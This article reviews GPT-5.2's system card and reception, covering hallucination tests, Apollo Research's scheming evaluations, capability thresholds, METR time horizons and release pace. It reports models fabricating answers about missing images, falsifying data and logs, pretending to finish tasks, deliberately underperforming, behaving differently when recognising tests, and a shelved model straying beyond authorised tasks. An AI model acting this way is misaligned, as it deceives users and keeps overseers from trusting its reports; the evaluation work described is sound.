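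OpenAI attributed the increase partly to GPT-5.2 prioritizing following instructions over declining to answer. Zvi Mowshowitz thought this "seems fine" in his newsletter review, *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*. If he were told to output only an integer and had no agreed way, such as −1, to signal a problem, he saw no better option.

Answering "I don't know" is more useful than that argument suggests. Companies often demand a bare number because a program will read it. If the model replied that the chart was missing, the program would probably reject the reply and somebody would notice, whereas a made-up number would go straight into the spreadsheet.

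Strict formatting can also explain at most about two-thirds of the increase. Under strict rules, GPT-5.2's rate of made-up answers was about 55 points higher than GPT-5.1's. Under lenient rules, which gave it more room to say that the image was missing, it still made up an answer 54% of the time, about 20 points more than GPT-5.1. The format affected GPT-5.2's honesty much more than that of GPT-5.1, which scored almost the same under both sets of rules.

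OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to admit failure when an image was missing, a tool was broken or a coding task was impossible. When images were missing, o3 failed to admit it 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. The tests may have changed a little since then, but GPT-5.2 seems to have lost much of the benefit of that training.

OpenAI said that in some coding tasks, the request didn't match the code GPT-5.2 had been given, and the model tended to write the whole missing program from scratch. OpenAI called this "arguably benign" because the model was making a real attempt and not falsely claiming success. That is reasonable, but it applies to only some of the tasks, and OpenAI didn't say how much of the eight-point rise came from them.

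Mowshowitz concluded that OpenAI had concentrated on common tasks while the underlying tendency to deceive had become "modestly worse". This fits the table, where GPT-5.2 improved on the kinds of prompts that had caused trouble in ChatGPT but got worse in more artificial situations. It would also explain how the deception rate on real traffic could fall at the same time. The card for GPT-5.4, the next general reasoning model, doesn't include the missing-image test, so it doesn't show whether that model did better.

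### Apollo Research's tests for scheming

Apollo Research, an outside organisation, tested GPT-5.2 Thinking for a more serious kind of deception called scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal against its developers' wishes. OpenAI summarised the findings in the card without giving rates.

Apollo found GPT-5.2 broadly similar to other recent models. It sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished a task, or deliberately underperformed when doing so would serve a goal given in its instructions. It rarely tried to subvert its developers covertly, and in these tests it did not commit sabotage or try to preserve itself. Apollo concluded that the model was unlikely to be capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming.

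The wording of a goal can greatly affect the results of tests like these. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 falsified a log in 3.4% of runs with a weakly worded goal and 21% with a strongly worded one.

GPT-5.2 may have been more aware of being tested than some earlier OpenAI models. A model that recognises a test might behave well only for that reason, so low rates of scheming are weaker evidence that it is safe. Three months later, Apollo found that GPT-5.4 deceived less than GPT-5.2 and did not deliberately underperform unless it had a goal, but its reasoning suggested that it often recognised the scenario as an evaluation and then decided not to manipulate its score.

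### Did GPT-5.2 make fewer factual errors?

In the launch announcement, OpenAI said that responses with errors were 30% less common than with GPT-5.1 Thinking. In the system card, it said only that GPT-5.2 Thinking was on par with or slightly better than its predecessors. For both comparisons, OpenAI used prompts from, or resembling, real ChatGPT conversations and had AI models look for mistakes.

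OpenAI published the card's figures as charts, and the values below are second-hand readings of them. The values for answers with search come from aigazine and those for answers without search from Mashable, as relayed in the blog post *GPT‑5.2: Reliability as a Product* (2025). All of them appear to be shares of answers with at least one major error.

| Answers with errors | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
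|---|---|---|---|
| With search, announcement | – | 8.8% | 6.1% |
| With search, system card | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| Without search, announcement | – | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Without search, system card | 16.8% | 12.7% | 10.9% |

If these readings are right, the two documents differ more in tone than in numbers. The 30% figure is the fall in the share of answers with errors, from 8.8% to 6.1%. It applies only when the model can search the web and uses the highest reasoning effort. Without search, the announcement's figures give a reduction of only 6%. GPT-5.1 was again a convenient baseline because, with search, it had made more errors than GPT-5.

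GPT-5.2 scored lower than GPT-5.1 on one outside index, −4 compared with +2, according to Mowshowitz. The index, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, rewards correct answers and penalises wrong guesses equally. GPT-5.2 Thinking was probably more accurate for people who used it with search, but there is little reason to think it had become much better at recognising when it couldn't answer a question, especially given the missing-image results.

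### Was GPT-5.2 dangerous enough to need extra safeguards?

The Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, requires extra safeguards for a model that reaches the level called High in any of three areas.

OpenAI treated GPT-5.2 as High capability in biology and chemistry, as it had GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. A model meets that threshold if it can meaningfully help a novice trying to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.2 could do this, but considered it "on the cusp" and applied the label as a precaution. The model beat the typical expert on questions about virology lab work but fell short of experts on a test of correcting published lab procedures.

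GPT-5.2 Thinking seemed to do worse than earlier models on another biology test because it refused or only partly answered 30% of the questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). When OpenAI counted all refusals as correct, the score was 83%, just above the experts' 80%. OpenAI uses this more cautious count to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold, which makes sense because somebody might find a way around the refusals.

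OpenAI ruled out that GPT-5.2 had reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement, which is performance equal to a good mid-career research engineer. GPT-5.2 did slightly better than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a specialised coding model released in November, at reproducing code changes by OpenAI's staff. But it solved only about 3% of a set of 20 real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the chart.

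A model rates High in cybersecurity if it would remove existing obstacles to large-scale attacks. OpenAI requires strong results on all three of its tests for that rating, though those results alone are not sufficient. GPT-5.2 Thinking did better than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on professional hacking puzzles (82% against 76%), but worse at reliably finding flaws in web software (69% against 80%) and slightly worse in simulated networks, where it completed six of nine scenarios instead of seven. OpenAI concluded that no version of GPT-5.2 was at all likely to reach High in either cybersecurity or self-improvement.

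Mowshowitz agreed that GPT-5.2 was not dangerous, but found it suspicious that a supposedly much smarter model was no better than Codex-Max in these areas. He took this as a sign that OpenAI had optimised GPT-5.2 for a narrow range of common tasks. At least some of the cybersecurity results have a simpler explanation. Codex-Max could keep working after filling its context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once), which helps a great deal in long hacking tasks.

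GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 for coding, came out a week later. It scored 87% on the web-software test, 18 points more than GPT-5.2 Thinking. In its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI still judged the model to be below the High threshold because it made too many mistakes for sustained operations, but expected models to cross the threshold "in the near future". The earlier conclusion was right about GPT-5.2 as tested, but a modified version was already much closer to the threshold.

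OpenAI first treated a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, eight weeks after launching GPT-5.2. Sam Altman announced the change on X, according to Fortune (2026). The model was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three tests, and it completed 80% of the simulated-network scenarios, compared with 53% for GPT-5.2-Codex. As with biology, OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had High capability but could not rule it out. The security company Irregular, which had tested all these models for OpenAI, called the label "a conservative deployment posture" in its *Model Evaluation* and noted that GPT-5.3-Codex had not completed any of its long, realistic attack scenarios.

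On 5 March, GPT-5.4 Thinking became the first general-purpose model with these safeguards. It solved five of Irregular's 11 long scenarios, while GPT-5.2 had solved one.

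## How was GPT-5.2 received, and what was said about faster releases?

Most reviewers thought GPT-5.2 was among the best models available for hard problems and long coding jobs. Many also found it slow and unpleasant to talk to, and it performed roughly level with its rivals in outside tests.

### Where outside tests ranked it

Artificial Analysis combines ten benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. GPT-5.2 at xhigh effort and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 73, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 scored 70, according to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*. These scores can't be compared with current ones. Claude Fable 5.2 led the index in November 2026 with only 65, so Artificial Analysis must have made it harder.

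GPT-5.2 was further behind on Artificial Analysis's separate test that penalises wrong guesses. It scored −4, while Mowshowitz listed Gemini 3 at +13 and Opus 4.5 at +10. The score depends on both knowledge and caution, so it doesn't show which GPT-5.2 lacked. On a set of physics research problems in the main index, GPT-5.2 scored 0%, compared with 9% for Gemini 3 and 5% for GPT-5.1.

GPT-5.2's coding rankings were mixed. It tied with Gemini 3 Pro at 62 on Artificial Analysis's Coding Index, two points ahead of Opus 4.5. On the official leaderboard of SWE-bench, where models fix real bugs in open-source software, it scored 71.8%, behind Opus 4.5 at 74.4% and Gemini 3 Pro at 74.2%. In LMArena's web development ranking, it was second to Opus 4.5. Most of these gaps are too small to rank the models, but a model with a clear lead in coding would probably have come first more often.

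People disagreed about GDPval, the office-work test on which OpenAI reported a large gain. Ethan Mollick, a management professor who writes about AI, called the new score "a very big deal". The forecaster Peter Wildeford suspected the test was "kinda fake" and wanted to see results from other evaluators first, including METR.

### METR's time horizon

METR is a non-profit research institute in Berkeley that tests how well AI models carry out long tasks. Its main measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a task takes a human expert. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, though the model may finish much faster.

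To find the horizon, METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. The model then attempts each task several times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*β*)

where *p* is the model's chance of success, *t* is the expert's time, and *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon.

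METR first estimated GPT-5.2's time horizon at high reasoning effort to be 6.6 hours, the longest for any model at the time. *2026-02-05 Daily Ai News* (Dan, 2026) gave METR's 95% confidence interval as 3 hours 20 minutes to 17 hours 30 minutes. The estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 and just under four hours for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. At 80% reliability, which matters more to anyone relying on the result, GPT-5.2's horizon was only 55 minutes.

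The interval is so wide mainly because METR had only about 230 tasks, few of them long, so a handful of results could move the estimate a lot. The estimate also depends on the choice of curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) found that reasonable alternatives lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. On 3 March, METR also corrected a mistake in its statistical model, which cut recent estimates by up to 20%. A 20% cut would put GPT-5.2 at about 5.3 hours. GPT-5.2 was probably an improvement on OpenAI's earlier models, but METR's figures can't establish that it beat Opus 4.5.

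METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and answers that a program can check. The human experts are new to each task, so they take longer than someone who already knows the project. Models have since become too capable for the old tasks. METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026).

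### Good at hard problems, slow and cold

Users' reports give a better idea of what those hours meant in practice. Three days after the launch, Willison had GPT-5.2 port a complex Python library to JavaScript in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding tool. It ran for nearly four hours without help and did exactly what he had specified. The programmer Aldo Cortesi gave Claude, Gemini and Codex the same large code reorganisation and went for a three-hour walk. When he got back, Gemini was stuck in a loop and Claude hadn't followed the specification, but Codex had written 4,500 lines across 40 files, which he called "pretty good".

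Cortesi's comment is one of several dozen that Mowshowitz collected in his review. They come from people who replied to him or whose posts he noticed, so they aren't a reliable sample of ChatGPT's users, but the praise and the complaints were consistent.

Users complained most often that GPT-5.2 was slow. The AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer, who had used the model since 25 November, found it "incredibly impressive, but too slow". He preferred GPT-5.2 Pro for deep research and GPT-5.2 in Codex for serious coding, but still used Opus 4.5 for everyday questions. One user waited seven minutes for GPT-5.2 to extract 1,000 words from a PDF. Another waited nearly an hour for Pro to make some slides and then got an error message.

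GPT-5.2's slow answers weren't always good. Abram Demski, who researches the mathematical theory of agents, tried three models on a difficult problem in his field. Opus 4.5 did best and Gemini 3 was close behind, while GPT-5.2 confidently asserted mathematics that he considered nonsense.

Many people also disliked the model's manner, which they described as corporate, humourless and argumentative. One compared it to a bad-faith cop crossed with an overzealous therapist. Training the model to flatter users less may have caused some of this. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, ranked GPT-5.2 alongside Opus 4.5 as the least sycophantic of the models he compared. But Opus 4.5 remained popular for conversation, so a model can avoid flattery without being cold.

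These complaints were awkward for OpenAI because the code red was supposed to make ChatGPT faster and more pleasant to use. Mowshowitz did not expect GPT-5.2 to solve that problem.

### Was it a turning point?

Mowshowitz concluded that GPT-5.2 was worth using for tasks that needed as much intelligence as possible, but was "not the step change" that its headline benchmarks implied. Three weeks later, Willison (2026) wrote that GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 felt like an inflection point, after which "a whole bunch of much harder coding problems open up".

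Both can be right, partly because they made different comparisons. Mowshowitz judged GPT-5.2 for all kinds of use, against its own benchmark scores and rivals such as Opus 4.5. Willison wrote only about coding, and compared the two new models with earlier ones. If two companies make the same advance within weeks of each other, neither has much of a lead, but programmers can do a lot more than they could in the autumn.

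Willison also thought the models had improved only incrementally. Small improvements can have a large effect on long jobs because errors accumulate. Suppose a coding job takes 100 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about 37% of such jobs, while one that does so 99.5% of the time will finish about 61%. The calculation is too simple, because real models can fix some of their mistakes, but it shows how a modest gain could turn a tool that usually failed into one that usually worked.

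METR's estimates fit this explanation. Between GPT-5 in August and GPT-5.2 in December, the 50% horizon of OpenAI's models grew by a factor of about 1.8. METR estimates that the horizon has doubled every 4.3 months since 2023, which would mean a factor of about 1.9 over the same period. GPT-5.2 was almost exactly on trend, so any threshold it crossed was in what programmers could use it for.

GPT-5.2's share of the credit is less certain. Willison later attributed the inflection to Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, both released in November, and left GPT-5.2 out. *November Inflection* (2026), an entry on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, includes GPT-5.2 but gives most of the credit to Opus 4.5 and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. It also mistakenly dates GPT-5.2's release to November, which suggests that people soon stopped distinguishing clearly between that winter's models.

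### Did releases speed up?

Grok 4.1 reached the top of LMArena on 17 November and lost the place to Gemini 3 the next day, according to Zero Shot Press' *The November Revolution*. Willison (2026) wrote in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that the position of supposedly best model changed hands five times that month among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

The table lists OpenAI's main releases from GPT-5 onwards and the two rival models that came out just before GPT-5.2. The dates for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 come from dmccreary's *AI Doubling Rate*. The last column shows the number of days since the previous OpenAI model in the table.

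| Model | Release | Days |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | – |
| GPT-5.1 | 12 November 2025 | 97 |
| Gemini 3 (Google) | 18 November 2025 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 24 November 2025 | |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 29 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 28 |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | |
| GPT-5.6 | Summer 2026 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | By September 2026 | |
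| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | |

Releases became more frequent, but OpenAI did not keep up a monthly pace for its main models. GPT-5.3-Codex was a specialised coding model, so ChatGPT's next general reasoning model after GPT-5.2 was GPT-5.4, 84 days later. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI released a new general-purpose flagship about every ten weeks on average. That interval is shorter than the 14 weeks between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but much longer than the four weeks between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

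The pace looks faster if the count includes specialised models. OpenAI released six models between 12 November and 5 March, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.2-Codex, or roughly one every three weeks.

Version numbers are a poor guide to how much changed. Jeff Wang, the chief executive of the coding company Windsurf, said in OpenAI's announcement that the step from 5.1 to 5.2 "undersells the jump in intelligence". Wang was a customer OpenAI chose to quote, but the later knowledge cutoff also suggests a bigger change than the version number implies. A higher number didn't always mean a longer time horizon, either. METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 was 5 hours 42 minutes, slightly below its first figure for GPT-5.2, although the March correction may account for the difference. By contrast, its estimate for Anthropic's models rose from 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus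 4.6.

### Can frequent releases get proper safety attention?

Mowshowitz saw no sign that OpenAI had been reckless with GPT-5.2, despite the report that executives had overruled staff who wanted more time. But he doubted that each model would get proper safety attention if OpenAI released a new one every month, and he worried that the company was "letting the frog boil". Each release might look only slightly riskier than the last, so nobody would ask how much had changed over a year.

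The timing of METR's work gives this argument some support. Running a time horizon evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and checking the results can take longer. METR added GPT-5.2 to its public list on 4 February, 55 days after the launch and one day before OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. In the spring, it still had no figure for GPT-5.5. METR's *February 2026 progress report* had already described even its enlarged set of tasks as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models were becoming too good for the tasks to measure. After the result for Opus 4.6, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* said the mood had gone from "feverish to panicked".

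Apollo Research and Irregular had examined GPT-5.2 for the system card, so OpenAI didn't release it untested despite METR's delay. But outside results can have little influence on how people use a model if they arrive only when the next one is ready.

Other commentators were less worried. In Paul, Weiss' *GPT 5.2 OpenAI Strikes Back*, Katherine Forrest, a lawyer who hosts an AI podcast with Scott Caravello, mentioned how soon the release had followed the code red and praised the model's performance on practical tasks and what OpenAI had written about its safety. A user called ASM, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought GPT-5.2 seemed rushed but called its successor "urgently needed". Dissatisfied customers naturally want a replacement soon, which helps explain why companies respond to complaints about a rushed model by releasing another one quickly.

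Customers also benefit from the competition. When GPT-5.6 turned out to be in the same class as Anthropic's best models, Anthropic again extended subscribers' access to Claude Fable 5. Willison attributed the extension to OpenAI's release.

One reply to Mowshowitz is that a small update needs only a small review, because most findings from a model that has already passed should still hold for one that is barely more capable. METR allowed for such updates when it evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. It extrapolated its time horizon trend aggressively over the next six months and concluded that further development would pose low risk in the scenarios it was considering, such as AI systems speeding up AI research. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 were all released in that period. OpenAI similarly published GPT-5.2's system card as an update to GPT-5's, and its *Deployment safety*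 page lists a late 2026 addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card that covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

This works only if the update is small, which may not be clear until someone has tested it. METR warned that it could not rule out a sudden break in the trend. Its conclusion also did not cover everyday failures such as inventing answers about missing images, which GPT-5.2 handled worse than GPT-5.1. GPT-5.2-Codex, released a week after GPT-5.2, was much better at finding flaws in web software. A light review makes sense for capabilities that developers can measure quickly, and a fuller one makes sense whenever those measurements change more than expected.

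Another reply is that companies develop several models in parallel, so a month between releases doesn't mean each model gets only a month of work. GPT-5.2 existed before the code red. But safety testers have to examine something close to the finished model, and the same specialists may have to test several models at once. So parallel development doesn't show that the company had enough people and time to test each model.

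In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. This is the best evidence that a fast schedule can still leave room for caution, since competition was at least as intense as it had been during the code red. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

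The decision is weaker evidence about December 2025, because OpenAI had since tightened its requirements. The company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that the stricter requirements were slowing its releases. That partly supports Mowshowitz, since more thorough safety work did take time that a monthly schedule might not have allowed. The delay was still fairly short, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.
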